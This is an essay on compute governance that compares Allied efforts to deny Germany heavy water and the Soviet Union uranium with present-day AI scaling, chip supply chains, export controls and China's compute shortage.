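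Efforts to deny Germany heavy water began in March 1940, a few weeks before it invaded Norway, when a French agent persuaded the owners of the Norwegian plant to hand over their whole stock of about 185 kilograms. After the Germans took control of the plant, the Allies tried to destroy it. In November 1942 two gliders carrying British engineers crashed on the way there, and the Germans killed the survivors. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos broke in at night and blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water, destroying about 500 kilograms, but the plant was working again within months. American bombers attacked in November 1943 and did little damage to the cells, which were in the basement, but the Germans gave up production and decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across a lake, killing eighteen people, most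 of them Norwegian civilians.

The Allied raids on Norway's heavy-water plant probably kept Germany from building a working reactor, since Heisenberg's last experiment seems to have failed for lack of heavy water. But they did not prevent a German bomb, because officials had decided against an industrial programme before the first raid.

The raids also succeeded because the Germans had made themselves dependent on a single plant, Vemork. Bombing it would not have affected Fermi's reactor in Chicago or the first Soviet reactor, because both used graphite, which many factories could make.

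### The attempt to buy the world's uranium

Groves wanted more uranium than his bombs required, to keep it from other countries. He set up a secret office, called Murray Hill, to locate uranium. Its staff compiled information on more than fifty countries, according to the Nuclear Museum, and Groves sent geologists to oil fields all over the world. In June 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust to buy up the uranium they found, with Groves as chairman. He put $37.5 million through a special account that was exempt from normal auditing.

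The Trust's main success was in the Congo. In September 1944, after long negotiations, the Belgian government in exile agreed to reopen Shinkolobwe and sell its ore to the Trust. The United States took nearly all of it during the war. According to State Department files, the allies' joint committee acknowledged that this left Britain without a reserve. The two countries did not agree to equal shares until 1946.

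In a secret letter of 3 December 1945 to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945), Groves estimated that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of uranium output. Historians often repeat this figure as a share of the world's known uranium, as Gordin does in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, but Groves counted only the output of countries that were already producing. The Trust's countries controlled just 35% of the large, low-grade deposits that he thought a government might develop in ten years or more if it ignored the cost. The rest were in the Soviet Union and Argentina.

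Groves told Patterson there was "no possibility" of controlling all the world's uranium, but he thought the Soviet Union could not use its own poor ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He also assumed that 100 tons of uranium and thorium, another possible nuclear fuel, was the minimum practical stock for an atomic project. On that assumption, the 97% was less reassuring than it looked, because a rival could manage without a large share of the world's uranium if it found about 100 tons somewhere.

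During these months Groves gave a series of forecasts for a Soviet bomb, which Gordin has collected. In September he told the War Department it would take 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy, and "more likely the latter". His public reasons were the state of Soviet industry and his low opinion of Soviet engineers. He also knew about the ore monopoly, which surely added to his confidence, but he could not mention it because it was secret.

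American industrialists encouraged him. According to the website War on the Rocks, an executive of Union Carbide, which ran the diffusion plant, told an official committee in 1945 that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build such a plant. The plant used over five million barriers, and he thought these alone would take the Soviets five years. His argument about factories would have been sound if the Soviets had needed to enrich uranium for their first bomb, but they used plutonium.

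### How the Soviet Union got its uranium

*Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) shows that the Soviet Union was short of uranium long before anyone tried to deny it supplies. Almost all the known deposits were in the Fergana region of Central Asia. Ore from the oldest mine there contained between 0.14% and 4.52% uranium oxide, and extracting the uranium cost ten times as much as extracting any other metal. Scientists could not get money to look for more uranium until they had found a practical use for it, but they needed more uranium to do the research. At the end of 1940 they had 1.5 tonnes.

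Stalin's government reopened one of the mines during the war and searched widely for new deposits in 1943 and 1944, without success. The secret police, the NKVD, then took over the mines and put prisoners to work in them. In the spring of 1945 the NKVD counted only 430 tons of ore. Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide around then, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000).

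In January 1943 a Soviet buyer ordered more than 450 pounds of uranium compounds through Lend-Lease, the American wartime aid programme. Officials refused at first, but Groves had them approve the order because he thought a refusal would reveal American interest in uranium, and he hoped to follow the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. The shipment was too small to matter, but his worry was a real one, since a rival can infer from a refusal that an obscure metal is important.

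Germany was a far more important source. In 1945, the Alsos mission removed more than 1,000 tonnes of ore from a salt mine near Stassfurt, in territory the Soviets were about to occupy. American aircraft also bombed a uranium factory at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, to keep it out of Soviet hands. Soviet search teams still found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide there.

The Soviets found about as much uranium again by tracing a German company's shipment. Two physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned from a factory's records that the company had shipped several hundred tons of uranium, but not where. They had one of its managers arrested, and under interrogation he named the town of Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. In the tenth one they visited, the two men found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide stored in a tannery.

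Altogether, the Soviet teams brought home from Germany about 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds, which contained roughly 250 tons of uranium if nearly all of it was oxide. That was enough for both the first Soviet research reactor, which took 46 tons, and the first production reactor, which took 150. Some of the German stock had originally come from the Congo through Belgium. By Groves's measure of 100 tons, the Soviet Union had enough uranium for an atomic project months before he wrote to Patterson about the 97%.

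For a longer-term supply, the Soviets turned to the uranium mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, describes a secret treaty of 23 November 1945 that made the Soviet Union the only buyer of Czechoslovak uranium, at cost plus a normal profit. He suggests that its drafters may have copied the Trust's agreement with Belgium, which Soviet spies had probably seen. Groves wrote to Patterson ten days after the treaty and did not mention Czechoslovakia. In March 1946 Charles Hambro, a British member of the Trust, asked in Prague about buying the ore, and Czech officials told him it was not for export. By 1948 the Jáchymov mines employed 7,966 people, including 3,563 German prisoners of war.

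The largest find was just over the border in Saxony, inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Zeman writes that in August 1945 nobody knew Saxony had the richest uranium deposits in Europe. East Germany, and later reunified Germany, produced about 220,000 tonnes of uranium, more than twenty times what the Manhattan Project had acquired worldwide. Soviet geologists also searched their own country much more thoroughly. *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (Ichikawa, 2021) discusses both this search and the demands on Eastern European governments. The search led to new mines in Central Asia, again worked by prisoners. Very few of them ever went free, according to the historian David Holloway, quoted in The New York Review of Books.

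Groves and his advisers wrongly believed that uranium was scarce. Hardly anyone had looked for it while its main use was as a pigment, so a few famous mines seemed to hold most of the world's supply. Gordin explains that people learned it was fairly plentiful only when governments rushed to find it after the war. The Trust's spending must have contributed to this rush.

### How much delay did denial cause?

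Khariton recalled that Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved the Soviet project a year. This is one participant's estimate, reported second-hand, but it is about as large as the year or two that Holloway thinks spying saved. If Kurchatov was right and the Americans had found those 300 tons first, the Soviet bomb might have come in the second half of 1950 instead of August 1949, which would still have been far earlier than Groves forecast.

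The delay that denial caused is harder to estimate. Mellor writes that the lack of uranium stalled the Soviet project in the first few years after the war, and Gordin lists it, along with ruined industry and civilian needs, among the things that slowed the project most. But until 1945 the Soviet Union was short of uranium because its government had not paid for enough exploration and its known ore was poor. The Trust caused neither problem, though after the war it kept the Soviet Union from making up the shortage with ore from the Congo.

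The dates also suggest that manufacturing, as well as ore, limited the Soviet programme after the German finds. By the summer of 1945 the Soviets had about five times the uranium that their first reactor needed, yet the reactor did not start until December 1946. In the meantime they had to learn to make very pure uranium metal and graphite in quantity. The production reactor followed in 1948 and the bomb in 1949. More ore would have helped them build more reactors and accumulate bombs sooner, but they would still have had to refine it.

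About a year therefore seems a reasonable guess for how long the whole American and British effort to withhold uranium delayed the Soviet bomb, though it could have been much less. Removing the ore at Stassfurt may have contributed more to the delay than the Trust's purchases, because the Soviets would otherwise have had that ore within weeks. Groves was right that the Soviet Union could exploit its poor deposits only by disregarding the cost, but Stalin did disregard it, and prisoners bore much of the hardship.

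## Why does frontier AI depend on computing power?

Frontier AI's need for chips has a less certain basis than an atomic bomb's need for fissile material, which follows from the physics of fission. Researchers found by experiment that language models improve steadily when developers use more compute on them, but nobody has proved that this must continue or that no method could achieve the same with less compute. Companies have still invested heavily in the expectation that it will continue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

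### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

A language model learns by guessing the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. Its loss measures how wrong the guesses are. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (also called weights). The loss fell smoothly as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of text or the compute. The curves were power laws, in which multiplying the input by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. When model size and the amount of text grew to match the compute, C, the loss was proportional to C^(−0.05). Ten times the compute therefore multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of 11%.

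That is a modest return on a tenfold increase. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), gives the more general form

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and A and α are numbers fitted to the data. It treats the law as a local description of experiments, since the slope can differ from one setting to another. The law also predicts loss, which is only loosely related to what a model can do for a user.

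Kaplan and colleagues also supplied a rule for the cost of training. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six per parameter for each token:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a fixed budget, a developer must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) favoured size. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues later trained more than 400 models and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that size and text should grow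 in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of the same training schedule for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it could be.

They tested their conclusion on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, scoring more than seven percentage points higher on a standard exam of general knowledge. It also took less compute to run. Gopher's developers had enough chips to train a better model, but did not yet know how to divide the compute between model size and training text.

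### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from text. Since OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, in 2024, developers have put much more compute into a later stage, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem in mathematics or programming, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes the major recent gains in capability to this stage.

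In reinforcement learning, generating attempts takes most of the time and updating weights takes much less, according to Cunningham (2026) in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. The speed of generating text often depends more on how fast a chip can move data through its memory than on how fast it can multiply.

Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, because they write out a long chain of working first. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹³ operations for a reply of 100 tokens, but 2 × 10¹⁵ if it first reasons for 10,000. Compute used in training can partly replace compute used in answering, and vice versa. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI accepts that longer reasoning is often the cheaper option for a task that the model can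 already solve if it reasons for long enough. But reinforcement learning can also make a model capable of tasks that no amount of reasoning would have let it solve before.

The shift makes the size of the largest training run a less reliable guide to progress. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again, though perhaps not for long, and noted that companies had kept building data centres in the meantime.

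### How many chips does one run take?

Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the most of any model in Epoch AI's summary of its main findings. Later models may well have taken more, since training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the same summary.

An H100 can in theory perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision often used for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each one manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, and the number of chips needed is:

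5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000

Finishing in 50 days would take twice as many chips. The number also depends on how much of the chips' peak speed the engineers can use. The example uses about 40%, but Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and links between chips. At 25%, the run would need about 234,000 chips. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour that Denain and Wu use, renting the 145,000 chips for the run would cost roughly $520 million to $1 billion.

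This is a large sum, but a leading company has far more than 145,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about twelve times as many.

### What the other chips do

Developers use most of the compute for a model before the final training run. They test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its rival Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The Chinese figures are based on spending that both companies disclosed when they listed their shares. All three estimates have wide margins of error. They also measure money, which overstates the amount of computation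 done in experiments because chips sit idle more often between small runs.

Serving users takes another large share of computing power. OpenAI has around a billion users, and in 2025 it split its computing power about equally between serving them and research and development, according to Epoch AI. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research and development half, they would have used about 5% of the total.

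The newest use is running many AI agents at once. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, such as writing and testing software. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how long the agents ran, so it doesn't mean they did three times as much useful work. The median researcher used more than $600 of compute a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that such usage had recently been doubling about every month.

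Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent software OpenClaw, ran up a bill of $1.3 million in a month for 100 agents, which he could have cut to $300,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. At those rates, 100,000 agents would cost between $300 million and $1.3 billion a month, so running them for a month could cost as much as the training run in the example.

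A country's whole stock of chips is a better measure of its position than a single record training run. A developer that gathers 145,000 chips for a hundred days can train a very large model once. It also needs chips for experiments to find out how to train the next model, and chips to run the model for economic or military use. Suppose that two countries hold exactly the same model and one has ten times as many chips. Both can copy the model at no cost, but each running copy needs chips, so the country with more chips can serve ten times as many users, run ten times as many agents, or let each agent reason for longer.

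The advantage could also compound. If agents become good at AI research, the country that can run the most of them will improve its models faster. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Epoch AI judged that this effect was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected it to grow within a few years.

Most AI chips probably belong to or serve companies other than the frontier developers, so a country's total stock overstates the computing power available for its best models unless the government or the market redirects the other chips to those developers.

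### Why governments try to control chips

The inputs to AI are compute, data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and talent. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest to govern because it is detectable, excludable (people can be denied access to it), quantifiable and made by few companies. The table gives the paper's ratings, which are judgements, not measurements.

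| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because of the power supply and cooling they need. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so the 145,000 in the example would draw about 185 megawatts. A dataset or an algorithm can be hidden on an ordinary disk, and counting researchers does not reveal what they know. But a government could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite pictures do not show whether its chips are training a model or doing something else.

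Computing power is excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever has a chip can disconnect it from the network, and two users cannot have the same computing time. Algorithms are harder to control because anyone who reads about one can use it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Data can stay private until someone publishes or steals them. A government can refuse visas to researchers, but a free country has little right to stop them from moving or thinking, and even one researcher can give away a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the atomic bomb.

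Chips are also easy to count, and their makers publish their speeds. Talent has no similar measure, since a scientist's citation count is a poor guide to their future work. Researchers can count the tokens in a dataset but cannot so easily measure their quality. However, arithmetic speed is an incomplete measure of a chip's performance, which also depends on memory. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips at 16-bit precision doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory took more than three years to double. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year when its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. A count of H100-equivalents, which ignores memory, would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

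The supply of advanced chips depends on a few firms, which the next section describes. Five American companies also held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Data, by contrast, come from many sources. Talent is somewhat concentrated in leading companies, but people change employers and take their knowledge with them.

The ratings support the claim that compute is the easiest input to control, but they do not establish that it is the most important. A government might choose to control chips mainly because it cannot control ideas. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about as much data and compute as earlier methods had used. They also concede that their focus on deep learning, which uses unusually large amounts of compute, biases them towards the view that compute matters.

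### Can a country make up for having few chips?

Epoch AI considered this question for developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. This is a realistic case because the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A new technique closes the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. If both become five times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

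Algorithmic efficiency has improved enormously, but estimates of the pace vary with what researchers measure. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. This range reflects cheaper chips as well as better algorithms, and it applies to running models, so it does not measure the rate of progress in training. One example of efficiency gains in training is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many, but calls that figure speculative.

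Part of the saving comes from models that use only some of their parameters at a time. LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of about 48 billion for each token. Cunningham applied the rule of six to the active parameters and Meituan's 35 trillion training tokens, and got about 1 × 10²⁵ operations. Training on the same text with every parameter active would have taken 33 times as many operations.

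A country with little compute could legitimately overtake the leaders only through better algorithms. A researcher might find a method that cuts the compute needed by far more than a factor of ten, and keep it secret. Having few chips may also encourage developers to try risky ideas that save compute. But testing ideas takes compute, and some discoveries, including the transformer, save more in large training runs than in small ones. The leaders can also pay more for talent and read whatever their rivals publish. For these reasons Epoch AI expects richer developers to innovate at least as fast as poorer ones, though it doesn't rule out a surprise.

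Copying the leaders' methods is easier, but it takes time. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances spread quickly between the two countries and that a tenfold lead in compute is worth one to two years. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could do a training run of the same size about 17 months later, which is consistent with that estimate. It could match the leader's older model sooner with better methods, but by then the leader would have those methods too.

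Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps the follower more than the leader. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models, and says that MiniMax alone extracted more than 13 million exchanges. A distilled model can come close to the stronger one on a narrow test. A model with 32 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark where R1 scored 97.3%. The gap was wider on a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8%.

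Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A company that relies on distillation is following others, since somebody else must first train the stronger model. A leading company can also keep its best model for internal use or for chosen customers. A distilled model still needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well in unfamiliar settings.

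Openly released weights save the recipient the whole cost of training. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A country with almost no training capacity can therefore get a fairly recent model immediately, but nothing better than what others choose to publish. It also needs chips to run the model. Storing the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H800s, and processing text would require more. Open weights matter less for China's own attempt to catch up, because many of the leading open models are Chinese. China offers these models to other countries.

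Theft is the only one of these routes that would give a country with little compute the frontier model itself. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or insiders could steal even weights that a company keeps private. Stolen weights are a finished product, unlike the bomb design the Soviet Union got from Fuchs, so the thief skips the training run. But the stolen model would soon be out of date, and the thief would need chips to run it widely or to train its successor. To stay at the frontier by theft alone, a country would have to keep stealing new models, and after the first theft companies would have reason to expect more attempts.

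### What Chinese developers say about it

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), which draws on reporting by the South China Morning Post, quotes him as saying that "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand". He said that American companies, by contrast, could put huge resources into the next generation of models. He was mainly complaining that experiments lose out when the same chips must also serve customers.

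Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief AI scientist, thought that the gap with the United States might be widening, because American companies kept some of their strongest models private. Speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who used to work at OpenAI, was more hopeful. He agreed that China needed better chipmaking, but also thought its researchers were missing "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm", which more chips would not supply. Developers who want more chips and funding have a motive to stress the shortage, but they also have a motive to play it down to reassure customers and investors, and their account fits the spending figures.

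A leaked transcript from July 2026 is weaker evidence. It purports to record a private meeting of about four hours in which investors questioned Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. He reportedly said DeepSeek had been allocated some 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused its next round of fundraising and that the leak had frustrated Liang, which suggests the meeting took place but does not confirm every number in the transcript. Liang was also raising money at the time. Cunningham found the four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, but estimated that training a frontier model would take eight to ten Huawei chips for each Nvidia one.

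Cunningham draws a less gloomy conclusion than Lin. He argues that a shortage of the best chips slows Chinese developers and raises their costs, but may increasingly affect how they design their models more than whether they can build them. His main example is LongCat, which Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. He estimates that the training run used about a fiftieth as much compute as Grok 4's, and the model performs below the leading ones.

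## Where in the chip supply chain can one country stop another?

No country makes a frontier AI chip alone. American companies design most of the best ones, a Taiwanese company makes them using Dutch machines, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory. The United States can stop China at several of these steps, but only if other countries cooperate. China has more power over the minerals and chemicals used to make chips than over the finished chips.

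### What makes a chokepoint?

Wilse-Samson's *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure* gives four conditions for a strategic chokepoint: a few firms or places account for most production, buyers lack a good substitute, important industries depend on the product, and a new source takes a long time to build. AI chips are plainly important. A country can use a chokepoint to stop another only if its government can also command the supplier.

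By this test, Norwegian heavy water was a chokepoint for Germany in the 1940s, but Congolese uranium was not one for the Soviet Union. Similarly, only some of the steps in making and running an AI chip are chokepoints.

| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Their position | Time to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US) | Many rivals, but US firms sell 96% of design software | Chinese firms already design AI chips |
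| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All EUV machines, about 90% of immersion machines | Into the 2030s for Chinese immersion machines at scale |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of the most advanced chips | More than four years for a new factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly all supply | China is at least four years behind |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | No rival of comparable scale | About a year for TSMC to expand, longer for a newcomer |
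| Server assembly | Quanta and others (Taiwan) | Many assemblers in several countries | About a year |
| Electric power | Local utilities | Each country has its own | No foreign supplier to replace |

### From a design to a finished chip

A designer such as Nvidia lays out billions of transistors in software and sends the plan to a factory. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts American firms' share of the market for this software at 96%. American firms also have 52% of the market for ready-made blocks of chip design, and Arm, a British firm with a Japanese owner, has another 43%. This has not kept other countries out of chip design. Huawei, for example, designs its own AI chips. Nvidia also has strong rivals in the US. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million of Nvidia's H100s,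 according to Epoch AI.

The factory builds the chip on a silicon wafer by using light to print one pattern on top of another. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A laser makes this light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Almost every material absorbs the light, so the machine steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) puts the price of an EUV machine at $150 million to $400 million. Only ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government has banned their export to China since 2019.

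Chipmakers can partly replace EUV with older deep ultraviolet machines, which use light of 193 nanometres. The better ones, called immersion machines, sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. A factory can print features too fine for a single exposure by exposing the most critical layers two, three or four times. This takes more machine time and spoils more chips, but Huawei gets AI chips this way. ASML ships about 90% of immersion machines too, so China still depends on ASML.

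Nick Brown, co-founder of the think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft, is confident that China will not make good enough immersion lithography machines in large numbers until some way into the 2030s. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, he explains that ASML, which makes these machines, spends more on research than toolmakers with many product lines. Brown wants the US and its allies to stop selling the machines to China, and his case is stronger the longer China would need to replace them. China seems to value them too, since it imported about 90 a year in 2024 and 2025. The machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. This gives ASML some control over machines it has already sold, which a supplier of uranium ore did not have after delivery.

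TSMC makes about 90% of chips from the 5-nanometre and finer generations, according to Wilse-Samson. An article on the legal and security website Lawfare says that virtually all the advanced chips used for AI come from Taiwan. Samsung and the American firm Intel also run advanced factories, but neither makes AI chips on TSMC's scale. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Even the leading firm therefore needed more than four years to reproduce abroad a process it already used at home, and a newcomer would also have to learn that process.

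High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data reach it quickly. Two South Korean firms and one American firm make nearly all of it. The Chinese firm CXMT has started producing HBM3, a generation the South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

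Advanced packaging joins the processor to the memory. TSMC mounts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that no other firm currently does this at comparable scale or with as few defects.

Assemblers then put the finished chips into servers. Taiwan dominates this step too, but less completely. It accounted for about two-thirds of the AI-related goods that Taiwan, Mexico and Vietnam exported to the United States in the second quarter of 2025, according to data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. The customs categories include some ordinary computer parts. Assembly is a poor place for one country to stop another because the industry can expand quickly. Quanta, a large Taiwanese assembler, planned to at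 least double its capacity by the end of 2026, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Moving Strongly into an Uncertain 2026* (2025).

Neither country can cut off the other's electricity without sabotage or an attack. JPMorganChase lists vast energy infrastructure among China's strengths in AI, and cheap power may partly make up for less efficient chips.

### Who can command the suppliers?

Firms outside the United States control most of the steps that are hardest to replace. Micron, an American company, is one of three memory makers, and American firms dominate design software, but the lithography machines are Dutch and the factories and packaging lines are Taiwanese. Washington also needs Japan's cooperation, because the Japanese firm Nikon sells most of the immersion lithography machines that the Dutch firm ASML does not. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a paper from Georgetown University's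 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that the United States and its allies together lead at nearly every step.

The United States has legal power over some foreign firms in the chip supply chain, because its law can apply to foreign products that depend on American technology. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes lithography machines that use light sources from Cymer, a company in California. The American Enterprise Institute recommends using this power over Dutch machines only as a last resort, because the allies would resent it. American officials have mostly relied on persuasion, as in January 2023, when the Dutch and Japanese reportedly agreed informally to limit sales of lithography machines to China.

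Persuading allies takes time, and they lose money by agreeing. ASML earned nearly $12 billion from China in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. The American Enterprise Institute complains that the Dutch did not extend their controls to advanced immersion machines until September 2024, which gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile them. But according to Mint's *US-China tech war*, ASML executives told investors in January 2024 that they expected no licences to ship their best immersion machines to China that year. Dutch restrictions were therefore reducing the company's sales before September, though they still allowed exports of slightly older machines.

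Even a cooperative supplier can fail to check its customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes a "massive failure" of US export controls in 2024, when TSMC did not do basic due diligence. Groves also depended on others in 1944, when he needed Belgian consent to buy the Congo's uranium. But he was asking Belgium to sell ore to its allies, while the US government is asking companies to give up a large customer.

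### Memory, packaging or power?

China is short of chips partly because of these restrictions. Companies outside China can buy whatever the factories produce, but the factories cannot keep up with demand. The best data come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which estimates what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when those four companies used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging output. TSMC expanded during 2025, and their share fell to 80–85%. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) then became the bottleneck. The four companies used almost all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025, partly because each new chip needed more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as its earlier H200.

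The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Memory's share of component costs rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. All three suppliers had sold nearly everything they could make, which is better evidence of a shortage than the rising cost share, since designers might simply have chosen to use more memory. Customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

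In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. Later, the shortage held up $1 billion worth of finished processors for Apple's iPhones at TSMC, according to TechSpot's *Tsmc articles*. Phones use ordinary memory, not HBM, but the same three companies make both.

Processor supply was less of a problem because the four designers used only about 11% of TSMC's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. Outbidding them will become harder as AI chips move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process and take a larger share of its wafers.

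Electricity supply limits data centres more than it limits chip production. A company that has chips may still have to wait for a grid connection, a delay that Epoch AI's data do not cover. Inflation, higher interest rates and public opposition are also among the things holding back American data centres, according to an essay by Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the semiconductor industry. World Journal summarises the essay in *「晶片戰爭」作者：AI供應鏈是美中下一個戰場* ("'Chip War' author: the AI supply chain is the next US–China battlefield").

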